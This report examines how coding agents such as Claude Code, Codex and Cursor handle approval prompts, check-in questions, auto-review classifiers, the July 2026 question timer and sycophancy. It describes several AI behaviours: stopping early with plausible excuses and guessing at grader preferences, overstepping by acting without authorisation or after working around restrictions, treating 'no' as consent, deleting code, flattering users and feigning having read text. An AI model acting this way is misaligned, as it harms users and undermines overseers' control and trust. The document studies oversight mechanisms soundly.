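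If the review is accurate, some stops were shortcuts that the model justified with respectable-sounding excuses, much like the "natural checkpoint" messages in benvanik's logs. Training could unintentionally produce this behaviour if graders gave a well-explained stop almost as much credit as finished work. In about one training episode in a thousand, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 guessing at what would please a grader, even where that differed from the task itself. But the review gives no details of the internal evidence, and Anthropic hasn't shown that grading caused the early stops.

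The malware reminder is the best-supported cause, but only of refusals that refer to an instruction. For unexplained questions, learned shortcuts and training to confirm risky actions seem more likely than overcorrection, because each has some connection to the behaviour Anthropic observed. None of these three explanations has been tested.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Anthropic is in the best position to test the overcorrection claim, because the test requires access to the model's training. It could train two copies of a partly trained model in the same way, except that only one would receive the training against sycophancy. Both copies would then work on identical tasks in the same version of Claude Code, with the same instructions, effort level and context limit.

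The tasks would need automatic checks for completion. For the rename, a script could count the files that still contain the old name and confirm that the agent ran the tests. Some tasks should include a real ambiguity or an irreversible step, so that the researchers can note whether each copy asked when it should have. They would count premature stops, check-in questions, refusals and over-actions separately. They would also need to give both copies some false claims to confirm that the training had made one less sycophantic.

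If overcorrection is to blame, the copy with the extra training should leave more requested work undone, even on tasks with no risk. If the two copies stop equally often, the claim is probably wrong, and variations on the same experiment could test the other causes:

- For confirmation training, Anthropic could make another pair of copies that differ only in that training. The copy that received it should ask more questions, particularly before steps that look risky.
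- For literal reading, it could compare "rename this function" with a request that lists all twelve files.
- For harness instructions, it could run the tasks with and without the malware reminder.
- For context, it could start the same task in a new conversation, in a long one and in one that the harness has just compacted.

Engagement tuning and cost saving are harder to test this way because they are motives. A model that asks too many questions behaves the same whether or not Anthropic intended it, so investigators would need to know what the company rewarded in training and why.

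The experiment would also need about 435 independent runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between early-stopping rates of 5% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for Anthropic, whose audit already puts each model through 2,600 sessions. Outside researchers could run Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in the same harness to find out whether early stopping had become more common, but they couldn't attribute a change to the training against sycophancy, because Anthropic changed many other things between releases.

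## Repeated approval prompts in Codex and Claude Code

Developers have complained about approval prompts in both Codex and Claude Code, mostly because so many of them concern harmless actions. These prompts come from the harness's permission settings, so their cause is clearer than when a model ends its turn with "Shall I go ahead?", which is often hard to explain.

### How a harmless command raises a prompt

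According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks each request against its deny rules, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. In Manual mode, the usual default until August 2026, it also asks about most edits and commands that no rule covers. A fixed set of read-only commands, such as those that list or search files, normally runs without a prompt.

Many prompts come from compound commands, which join several commands on one line. Claude Code checks each part separately so that an unapproved command can't run just because it's joined to an approved one. Some combinations trigger a prompt even when every part is harmless. For example, Claude Code asks before the agent moves to a different folder and runs the version-control program git there, because git can run scripts stored in that folder. An agent looking for getUser could therefore trigger a prompt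 by entering a subfolder and searching it with git. Unusual paths can also trigger a prompt. On Windows, a path that points to another computer can send that computer the user's credentials. Claude Code also asks when it can't fully parse a command.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex can, by default, edit files and run commands inside the project, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. It could therefore rename a function in twelve files without a prompt, but ask for approval when the tests download something. OpenAI explains that full access depends on both the sandbox setting and the approval policy, so a developer who changes only one may still be restricted by the other.

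### Complaints about Codex and Claude Code

*Codex VSCode Extension*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, opens with a complaint from a developer who had chosen full access so that Codex could finish a job alone, but had to approve every change. The prompt didn't show what the change was. Another user approved about 20 commands per request, and a third had spent 20 minutes clicking and still wasn't done.

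One user in the thread asked a simple question in Chat mode and had to approve 23 terminal commands to get the answer. The user thought Codex was using terminal commands because it couldn't read the files through the editor. This is plausible, since OpenAI's current documentation says Codex in read-only mode can read files but needs approval to run commands. The user liked the model, but the approvals made them regret opening Codex every time.

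Some users in the thread solved the problem. One told Codex to edit files with its editing tool instead of terminal commands, and another said this worked for them. In those cases, the model had contributed to the approval prompts by using terminal commands, which the harness restricts more tightly. Others changed their settings or went back to an older version. One user's configuration included a setting name that isn't in OpenAI's current documentation, so Codex may have ignored it.

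Mismatched settings can't explain every case. In *Codex CLI and IDE Prompting for Approval to Edit Files*, a Windows user still got prompts after changing both settings to allow full access, updating the software and resetting the settings. Another user in the thread had the problem on Windows but not in a Linux virtual machine, which suggests a bug. According to a post in *VS Code OpenAI Codex keeps asking permission*, the prompts stopped after a fix and then returned. A later reply in *Codex VSCode Extension* lists several bug reports about ignored settings, but ChatGPT compiled the list, so it is weak evidence until checked.

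Full access may also leave some checks in place. *Codex playwright mcp needs approvals in latest update* describes new prompts for Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser. A reply, apparently from OpenAI, suggested that the prompts came from additional checks on browsers and tools.

Claude Code users had similar trouble. In *Add option to disable 'Command contains quoted characters in flag names' warning*, AndersHeie reported that after an update Claude Code asked for approval of every command with quoted text in its options, including commits with ordinary messages, which AndersHeie's rules already allowed. Another user was so tired of prompts about file searches and read-only git commands that they now ran Claude Code without approval prompts. A third left the agent to work and came back to find that it had asked for permission very early in the task. The prompt delayed that user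 as much as a check-in question would have.

In *Codex Auto-Editing Files Without Permission in VS Code*, a user makes the opposite complaint, that Codex used to ask for confirmation before changing files and now edits them directly. The user calls this unsafe and wants Codex to ask before every edit.

### What the 93% approval rate shows

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says the constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the acceptance rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

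The approval rate could reflect needless prompts, inattentive users or both. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten dangerous commands. A careful user might reject those ten and another 60 that they wanted done differently. A careless user who rejected 70 at random would, on average, stop fewer than one of the ten. Both users would approve 93% of the prompts. It is also unclear how much harm the rejections prevented, because Anthropic hasn't published how many of the rejected actions were dangerous.

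A 97% approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, because a high rate can be correct. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer denied seven of the 720. If that reviewer was about right, a perfectly attentive person would have approved 99% of the prompts. The ratio depends on the sandbox and the kind of work, so it may not apply to Claude Code.

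Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap is weak evidence that users approve permission requests without paying attention, because a plan proposes how to do the whole job, and people have reasons unrelated to safety for revising one.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence. Partway through each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. However, the testers had less to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for instance by working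 faster. And Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, suggests that the problem extends beyond the laboratory. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading and approving each request "exhausting", and another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

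Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Knowing about security incidents didn't seem to help either, since 70% of the developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice did so, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may be reluctant to admit that they approve actions without checking them.

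One problem is that a prompt may give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate the risk per prompt.

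Approval prompts also drive people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Anthropic attributes the increase to growing trust, but fatigue would produce the same increase, and the two are hard to tell apart in usage data.

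### Automatic review of routine actions

Anthropic's earlier remedy was to reduce the number of prompts through sandboxing features, introduced in *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, and adds that this works only if the sandbox is correctly configured.

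Both companies then added a second model to review the remaining actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project normally go ahead without review, while most shell commands go to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward approval. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower check reviews any that the filter flags.

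If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one more attempt rather than the loss of a night's work.

In Anthropic's first tests of auto mode, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by its staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though that is a small sample and amounts to only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

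There may be few such people. In the study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers had stopped. Another 110 would have gotten past both. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans starting August 14, 2026. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

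OpenAI released its equivalent for Codex in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about the other three, so the user would have faced three interruptions instead of 720. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic test cases of overeager behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the system into approving commands, and that it doesn't guarantee security.

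On November 6, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that makes Claude Code deny any tool call that would otherwise wait at a permission prompt, then continue the turn. If a developer leaves the agent renaming getUser overnight and the test command needs approval, the agent could finish all twelve files and report that it couldn't run the tests. That would leave the developer much less work in the morning than if the agent had stopped at the prompt. Denial is also the cautious choice when nobody answers, whereas the question dialog that angered users in July continued without an answer.

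### Rules and the model's choices

An approval prompt enforces a rule that the user can inspect, whereas a check-in question is the model's choice, so they need different remedies. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, so telling the model "don't ask for confirmation" may change its behavior but not which commands Claude Code holds for approval. Conversely, a developer could approve every edit in advance and the model could still end its turn with "Shall I go ahead?", because that message contains no tool call and so no permission rule applies to it.

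Automatic review blurs this distinction. Because the classifier reads the user's messages, a typed instruction can now count as permission for an action. Users can read the classifier's default rules but can't always predict how it will apply them to a particular command. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off in Codex, whose reviewer can consider the user's intentions but is less predictable than a fixed rule.

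Anthropic says auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, except when the user's prompt or a skill (a set of reusable instructions) explicitly relies on them. A developer who uses auto mode to avoid approving commands may therefore also miss useful questions, such as which of two unrelated functions called getUser to rename.

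## The July 2026 backlash against agents that stopped asking

For two days in July 2026, Claude Code continued working when users didn't answer its questions. The change affected AskUserQuestion, a tool that lets the model show a dialog with a question and several possible answers partway through a task. Previously, the agent waited indefinitely for a reply. In *Claude Code*, a long reconstruction of the episode, Alders (2026) traces the change to version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on July 1 and which gave users 60 seconds to reply.

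Developers had complained for months about agents that stop to ask, and some welcomed the timer. Others objected strongly enough that Anthropic made it optional on July 3.

### How the timer worked

nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) summarises what Alders found in the program's code ("AFK" means away from keyboard). For the first 40 seconds the dialog looked like any other question, and a countdown appeared only for the last 20. When the time ran out, the harness told the model that the user might be away and that it should "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." If the user had answered only part of a question with several parts, the harness submitted that part and the model guessed the rest.

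The article's headline is misleading, because the timer didn't apply to approval prompts. The article also uses the episode to promote no-code platforms, so its broader warnings deserve some caution.

Anthropic didn't mention the timer in any of the 30 entries in its release notes for 2.1.198, or in the 24 for 2.1.199. It had covered changes to the tool 15 times in earlier notes, so it can't have thought the tool too minor to include. On July 2 a user, Aleksey Nogin, filed a bug report, and within an hour another user had pointed to an undocumented environment variable that controlled the timeout. The report drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments, which is a lot for a bug report but doesn't show what share of users minded.

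Version 2.1.200 followed on July 3, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026). In the release notes, Anthropic wrote that the dialogs would "no longer auto-continue by default". Users who want a timer can now choose 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes.

Some people kept running into the old behaviour. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a blog post dated July 9, 2026, a developer describes three occasions when they thought about a question from Claude Code for what felt like a few seconds and found that the agent had already picked an answer. The developer was probably still running version 2.1.198 or 2.1.199.

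Sixty seconds was too short even for the people the timer was meant to help. A single ten-minute wait would take up about 2% of an eight-hour unattended overnight run, and it would give a person at the keyboard time to look something up. The shorter timer has a real advantage only if the agent asks many questions, since ten of the longer waits would take an hour and 40 minutes.

### The developer's apology

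The developer responsible, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, apologised on Hacker News after Alders's article appeared there. Users had told the team that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and the timer was meant to help. Feedback inside Anthropic had been good, but Shihipar wrote that the change should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog.

Anthropic's staff may have been a poor test group. Willison (2026) notes in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that 65% of the team's product engineering changes now come through Claude Tag, which lets people work with Claude from Slack. People who hand off work this way are less likely to be watching a terminal when a question appears. One commenter told Thariq that people outside Anthropic are unlikely to be as well equipped for long unsupervised runs.

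Many replies were friendly, but others objected to one developer taking the blame. They asked why nobody else had caught the missing changelog entry, and whether a single person could change how so many customers work. Thariq replied that the decision really had been Thariq's own. One user suggested separate stable and beta versions of Claude Code, so people who rely on consistent behaviour could avoid such experiments.

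### Similar timers in Codex and Cursor

A commenter in the same thread claimed that OpenAI was "standing firm" on a 60-second timeout in Codex that users couldn't disable. This is partly right. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide that a software vendor publishes under a pen name, describes the same behaviour in Codex's Plan mode. It happens because the model can include an optional field with a question that allows the program to answer it automatically after the timeout.

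As of July 31, Codex had no setting to turn this off, and a request for one was still open. Users could remove the timer themselves, though. Mercer suggests telling the model never to set the field, which worked for some people but not others, or installing a hook that deletes the field before the question reaches the screen. The Hacker News commenter also mentioned customers who had modified Codex's public source code.

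Cursor users had been complaining about a time limit on answering the agent's questions before Anthropic introduced one. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a developer describes brainstorming sessions in which the agent asked up to ten questions at once and moved on before the developer could finish, losing the answers already written. Another user put off answering and returned to find that Cursor had told the model the user chose to skip. Someone replying for Cursor agreed that both problems were real but defended the default as best for most users.

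The delay was also unpredictable. *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* reports waits from about 44 seconds to three hours, unrelated to whether the user was active or the computer had gone to sleep.

In June 2026 someone from Cursor said in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken* that recent builds had removed the timer and that questions would wait indefinitely. The user who had reported the problem then tried leaving the question alone, typing half an answer, and selecting an option without submitting it, and the question timed out each time. Still, Cursor had evidently decided to drop its timer before Anthropic shipped one.

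| Product and period | What happened when nobody answered | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, first half of 2026 | The model received a message that the user had skipped the questions | No setting |
| Claude Code 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | After 60 seconds, the model received a message that the user might be away | An undocumented environment variable |
| Claude Code from 2.1.200 | The dialog waits | Already off by default |
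| Codex Plan mode, July 2026 | Codex could select an answer after an interval, reportedly 60 seconds | No setting, but a hook or an instruction could help |

Cursor's message was the worst of these because it was false. A model told that the user skipped a question may reasonably act as if the user has no preference. Claude Code's message at least described what had happened, so a cautious model could have put off the risky part of the job.

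By September OpenAI was testing a better design, which follows its guide's advice about asking questions without ending the turn. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version in which a question appears as a small indicator while the agent keeps working, and the user opens it when convenient. In Vaughan's example, an agent needs to know whether a renamed symbol should stay backward-compatible. An agent renaming getUser could update all twelve files while it waits for an answer and deal with the old name last.

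New questions in this version still show a countdown, but it disappears once the user opens the question or starts typing, which is roughly what the Cursor user had asked for. The feature was not yet in a stable release on September 5.

### Whether the question dialog was a safety gate

The main disagreement was over the dialog's purpose. Thariq "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate" when building it, but acknowledged that some users had come to treat it as one.

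Users can't count on the model to ask a question before a dangerous step, because the model decides whether to ask. If it is confidently wrong about which database it is about to delete, it won't ask. One commenter argued that protection has to come from outside the model, by limiting what it can do. Approval prompts and sandboxes work this way, and the timer changed neither.

But many people had turned those protections off or approved particular commands in advance. nocode.tech gives the example of an agent that asks "staging or production?", meaning whether to release software to a test system or to real customers. If the user has already approved the release command, no approval prompt will appear, so the question is the last chance to prevent a mistake.

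Others relied on the dialog in different ways. One person who replied to Thariq saw it as a final defence against prompt injection, because the user can intervene before the agent acts on something it has read. Another had built pauses for human input into automated workflows. A third pointed to Superpowers, a popular plugin that begins by asking many questions about what the product should do. Those questions lose their purpose if the agent guesses the answers when a timer runs out.

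The users have the stronger case about the default. An unreliable gate still catches some mistakes, and the model presumably asks most often when it is unsure, which is when its guess is most likely to be wrong. Removing the gate without notice was also worse than never offering it, because people had chosen their other settings assuming the agent would wait for their answer when it asked a question.

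Most of the objections concerned potential rather than actual damage. One commenter worried that the agent might overwrite work not yet saved to version control. Another replied that lost files are fairly easy to rebuild from the conversation history, and said they had once recovered a deleted project that way. Neither backups nor conversation history would help much if the agent had changed a remote server or sent something through a web browser.

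One of the more useful comments argued that the tool handles questions about authorisation, missing information and preferences, which shouldn't share one timeout. In the renaming job, the agent needs authorisation to publish the result, information about which of two unrelated getUser functions the user means, and the user's preference on whether to keep the old name as an alias. The agent could safely guess the preference after a minute, but it should never take silence as permission to publish. But a harness could enforce this only if the model labelled its questions correctly, and a model that underestimates a risk would probably mislabel the question too.

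### Users who supported the change

The timer addressed a real problem, one that even its best-known critic, Alders, had experienced. Replying to Thariq, Alders described walking away from what should have been an hours-long job and coming back to find that Claude had asked a question early on. Alders objected to how Anthropic had introduced the change.

A few people thought the 60-second timeout was the right length and should be on by default. One said the models were now good enough to choose an option themselves and let the user correct it afterwards, which makes it easier to manage many agents at once. This is sensible for someone whose agents make reversible changes in separate copies of a project. If ten agents are each waiting for an answer, most of them sit idle while the user deals with the others.

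A larger group in the thread liked the feature but wanted to choose when to use it. One of them wanted to turn it on for single sessions, such as just before bed, while still requiring the agent to stop before deleting anything or changing outside systems. Two days after the optional version came out, Tsukuboshi (2026) welcomed it in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, but recommended a longer timeout, or none, for tasks that involve important decisions.

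Tsukuboshi also says that when the time runs out, Claude Code takes whichever option is selected in the dialog. That differs from the message in 2.1.198 about using its best judgement, so either Anthropic changed the mechanism or one description is incomplete. This matters to users because the selected option may simply be the first on the list.

How much people want an agent to run alone depends partly on their work. One commenter, whose sessions often lasted one to five days, found that useful hands-off time depended on how clearly they could specify a result the agent could check. Hands-off time might be days for bug hunting or reverse engineering, but was usually under an hour for building a new product. A developer with more than 20 years of experience preferred quick cycles, to avoid paying for work that has to be thrown away.

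Another user found that ordinary language worked fairly well with Opus 4.8 and Fable. Telling the agent "I'm going to go make dinner" usually got it to continue alone, while "keep me in the loop" made it work more cautiously. This has an advantage over a timer, which can't distinguish a user who has left from one who is thinking.

### The "proceed without asking" passage

Claude Code's system prompt also tells the model that the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". For that reason, the paragraph Milco found in the prompt bans questions such as "Want me to…?" before reversible work. Milco was using Claude Code in manual mode and was watching, so the premise was false in this case.

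Milco found the paragraph after a week of frustration with an agent that kept starting work Milco hadn't approved. The agent produced the text, but Milco also searched the Claude Code program file and found it there in two places. Anyone with the program can repeat the search. The agent is very unlikely to have invented text that also appears in the file, so the paragraph was almost certainly in the prompt on Milco's personal machine.

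On Milco's enterprise account, the agent said it did not have the instruction, although the program there also contained the text. Milco concluded that Claude Code adds the instruction only under certain conditions, perhaps because Anthropic withholds it from business customers or is testing it on some users. Milco cites no confirmation from Anthropic, but the passage resembles the instructions Anthropic publishes for Fable 5.1, which also allow offers of further work once the task is done.

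This instruction is arguably a bigger change than the timer, which still let the model ask and left control with anyone who replied within a minute. An agent that follows the instruction may never ask, so the user gets no dialog or countdown. It still has to stop for destructive actions and for changes of scope that the user must decide. It could choose an approach the user dislikes, but it shouldn't delete a database without checking.

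To fix this, Milco added a section to CLAUDE.md, the file in which users keep standing instructions. The section quotes the original paragraph, cancels it, and states that the user is watching and can answer at any moment. It also requires the agent to ask the user about every technical decision that has more than one defensible answer. An agent that took this literally could, when renaming getUser, ask about comments, documentation and log messages, which are the kind of check-in questions that other developers complain about. Milco calls the section a temporary patch and doesn't report how well it worked.

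### Earlier complaints that agents acted too soon

Users were complaining about agents that acted without asking well before July. In *Frustrating prompt updates thisweek?*, about a Cursor version from late February 2026, a developer said Opus 4.6 had been amazing a week or two earlier but now raced through rounds of debugging and fixing despite instructions to ask before proceeding. The developer suspected a change in Cursor's system prompt. Someone replying for Cursor said the team knew agents were too proactive, that debug mode was especially prone to this, and that a user's written rule is a strong hint but not a guarantee.

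A couple of weeks later, when Opus 4.6 was the newest model in Claude Code, benvanik's stop hook was catching the assistant asking for permission to continue. The same model may therefore have asked too much in one harness and too little in another, which makes it harder to blame either fault on the model alone.

In March 2026 developers had a long discussion prompted by a session in which an agent treated the answer "no" as consent. Several said that coding agents also mistake questions for orders. One had asked only where a project defined its database connection and got 100 new lines of code. When asked to undo this, the agent deleted 1,000 lines and two files. Others had started to specify in their messages that a question was just a question. Agents make this mistake partly because people do phrase orders as questions, and some users would be annoyed if an agent answered "could you fix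 this?" with only a yes.

Agents that don't ask can cause harm beyond annoyance and lost code. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had acted on real websites without authorisation, usually after working around a restriction.

Users' expectations clash most directly in *How to stop Codex from rushing fixes?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The first poster had asked Codex to analyse some bugs. Codex said it had found the cause and asked permission to fix it, but the fix had no effect. When the poster told it to keep looking, it made another change without asking, which also failed. A second user was unsympathetic and asked whether they would now have to add "and work on them" every time they told Codex to "plan the next steps".

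The first poster replied that they didn't object to Codex acting once it had pinpointed the cause, only to it acting on a guess, which they said it hadn't done before. So neither user wanted to have to approve a fix that was obviously right. A rule of always asking or never asking would have failed one of them, and what the first poster wanted requires the model to distinguish a diagnosis from a guess. A third user had the opposite problem. They had told their agent that speed didn't matter and that it should "produce good science", and it spent too long on research.

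The ambiguity of "plan the next steps" is a simpler problem, because the harness can let the user choose which meaning applies. Codex's editor extension used to have a switch between chatting and acting. In *Why did you remove ask mode in VSCode extension!?*, a user who wants it back objects to having to edit an instruction file or repeat a key phrase to get the same result. A switch wouldn't have helped Milco, who was already in manual mode, but it would help someone who only wants to know where the database connection is.

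## Complaints about agreeable models compared with complaints about obstructive ones

Users also complain about models that agree too readily. In April 2025 they objected when ChatGPT began to flatter them, and that summer developers mocked Claude Code for telling them they were "absolutely right". But in August many ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI removed a model they valued for its warmth.

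### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised almost any idea. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas, and that ordinary users, AI experts and former executives were all worried. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

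OpenAI responded within days, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as something OpenAI uses to teach its models. Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin", and the forum user accused OpenAI of sidestepping the main concern.

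The second explanation, three days later, was much more specific. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them used the thumbs ratings as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI included no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. Willison was much happier with this post and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

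OpenAI had also not acted on a warning from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage of its process. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI sided with the users who liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

Users seemed to approve of the model in a small test, but users later objected to it in public. The two groups may have been different people. An A/B test measures averages, so many users who enjoy or ignore flattery can outweigh a few who find it disturbing. Users may also like compliments at first and grow sick of them with repetition. In either case, asking users to rate single replies is a poor way to find the problem.

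OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and to consider letting volunteers test some updates first. It also admitted that it had left the update unannounced because it expected the change to be subtle. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it left the question timer out of its release notes.

### "You're absolutely right!"

*Claude says “You're absolutely right!” about everything*, a summary of a bug report with the same title, describes a user of Claude Code version 1.0.51 who typed "Yes please" and got the reply "You're absolutely right!", even though the user hadn't made a claim. The report reached Hacker News in August 2025 and received 773 points, according to a copy of the discussion on frontpage, a site that republishes Hacker News threads.

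Some of the replies were jokes, and one commenter pointed out that the phrase was the first post from Claude's official account on X. Not everyone minded the habit. One person who had noticed similar enthusiasm from Google's Gemini ignored the first paragraph of every response.

Other commenters described a more serious problem. One said that Claude would often agree when accused of a mistake, even if its answer was correct. Another was designing software with a model that changed its recommendation at every follow-up question and called the latest version the best. A third asked Claude and Gemini about a workaround in a data model. Claude called it a great idea and explained how to do it, while Gemini said never to do it. The commenter thought the right answer was somewhere between the two, so the model that disagreed wasn't necessarily more accurate.

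*absolutelyright.lol* (yoavf, 2025) keeps a public tally of how often Claude Code calls yoavf "absolutely right" or just "right". yoavf jokingly describes the project as "scientifically rigorous". The tally covers one developer's sessions and doesn't record whether yoavf was right. Like benvanik's stop hook, it also depends on set phrases, so it would miss an agent that gave in using different words.

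Anthropic tried to reduce sycophancy through both the model and Claude Code's system prompt. It presented Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, as less sycophantic, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). But it evidently still thought the model needed instructions. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy of the prompt from December 9, 2025, tells Sonnet 4.5 to avoid excessive praise such as "You're absolutely right", to put technical accuracy ahead of the user's beliefs, to disagree when necessary, and to investigate when it is uncertain.

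This is better than only banning the phrase, since a ban could leave the agent just as likely to accept a false correction. Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of whether the instruction worked. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had overconstrained Claude Code and could delete many of its rules, so newer versions may not contain this instruction.

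Some developers think the phrase "You're right" is useful. Each part of a language model's reply depends on what it has already written, so opening with the phrase may make the model more likely to drop its old approach and follow the user's correction. This is plausible but untested. If it is true, removing the phrase could make an agent less likely to accept valid corrections, but keeping it would also make the agent more likely to follow mistaken ones.

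### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Willison (2025) explained in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period and that old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users could select it.

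Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for instance as a friend or companion, about 13% described relying on it for work, and 6.3% did both.

Many people were also angry that they hadn't been given a choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). The figure was 51.6% for posts that used the strongest terms, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. The collection came from 381 accounts, which averaged almost four posts each, so it describes a committed group rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

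Users kept posting under #keep4o for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates demand, because only paying users could choose the model. Willison puts the service's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000 people.

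The protest doesn't prove that people want flattery. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so the protesters were asking for a version that OpenAI considered more balanced. People can enjoy a friendly tone without wanting praise for bad ideas. Some users also thought GPT-5 performed worse. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who had valued GPT-4o's sharp criticism of their fiction. This user said GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and pretended to have read their story.

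*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found a similar mixture in Japanese and English posts. Some people missed a companion, while another said the new version sometimes contradicted itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes the claim that the newer models had lost their empathy. It suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. But a grieving user could still be right that the old model gave better feedback on fiction.

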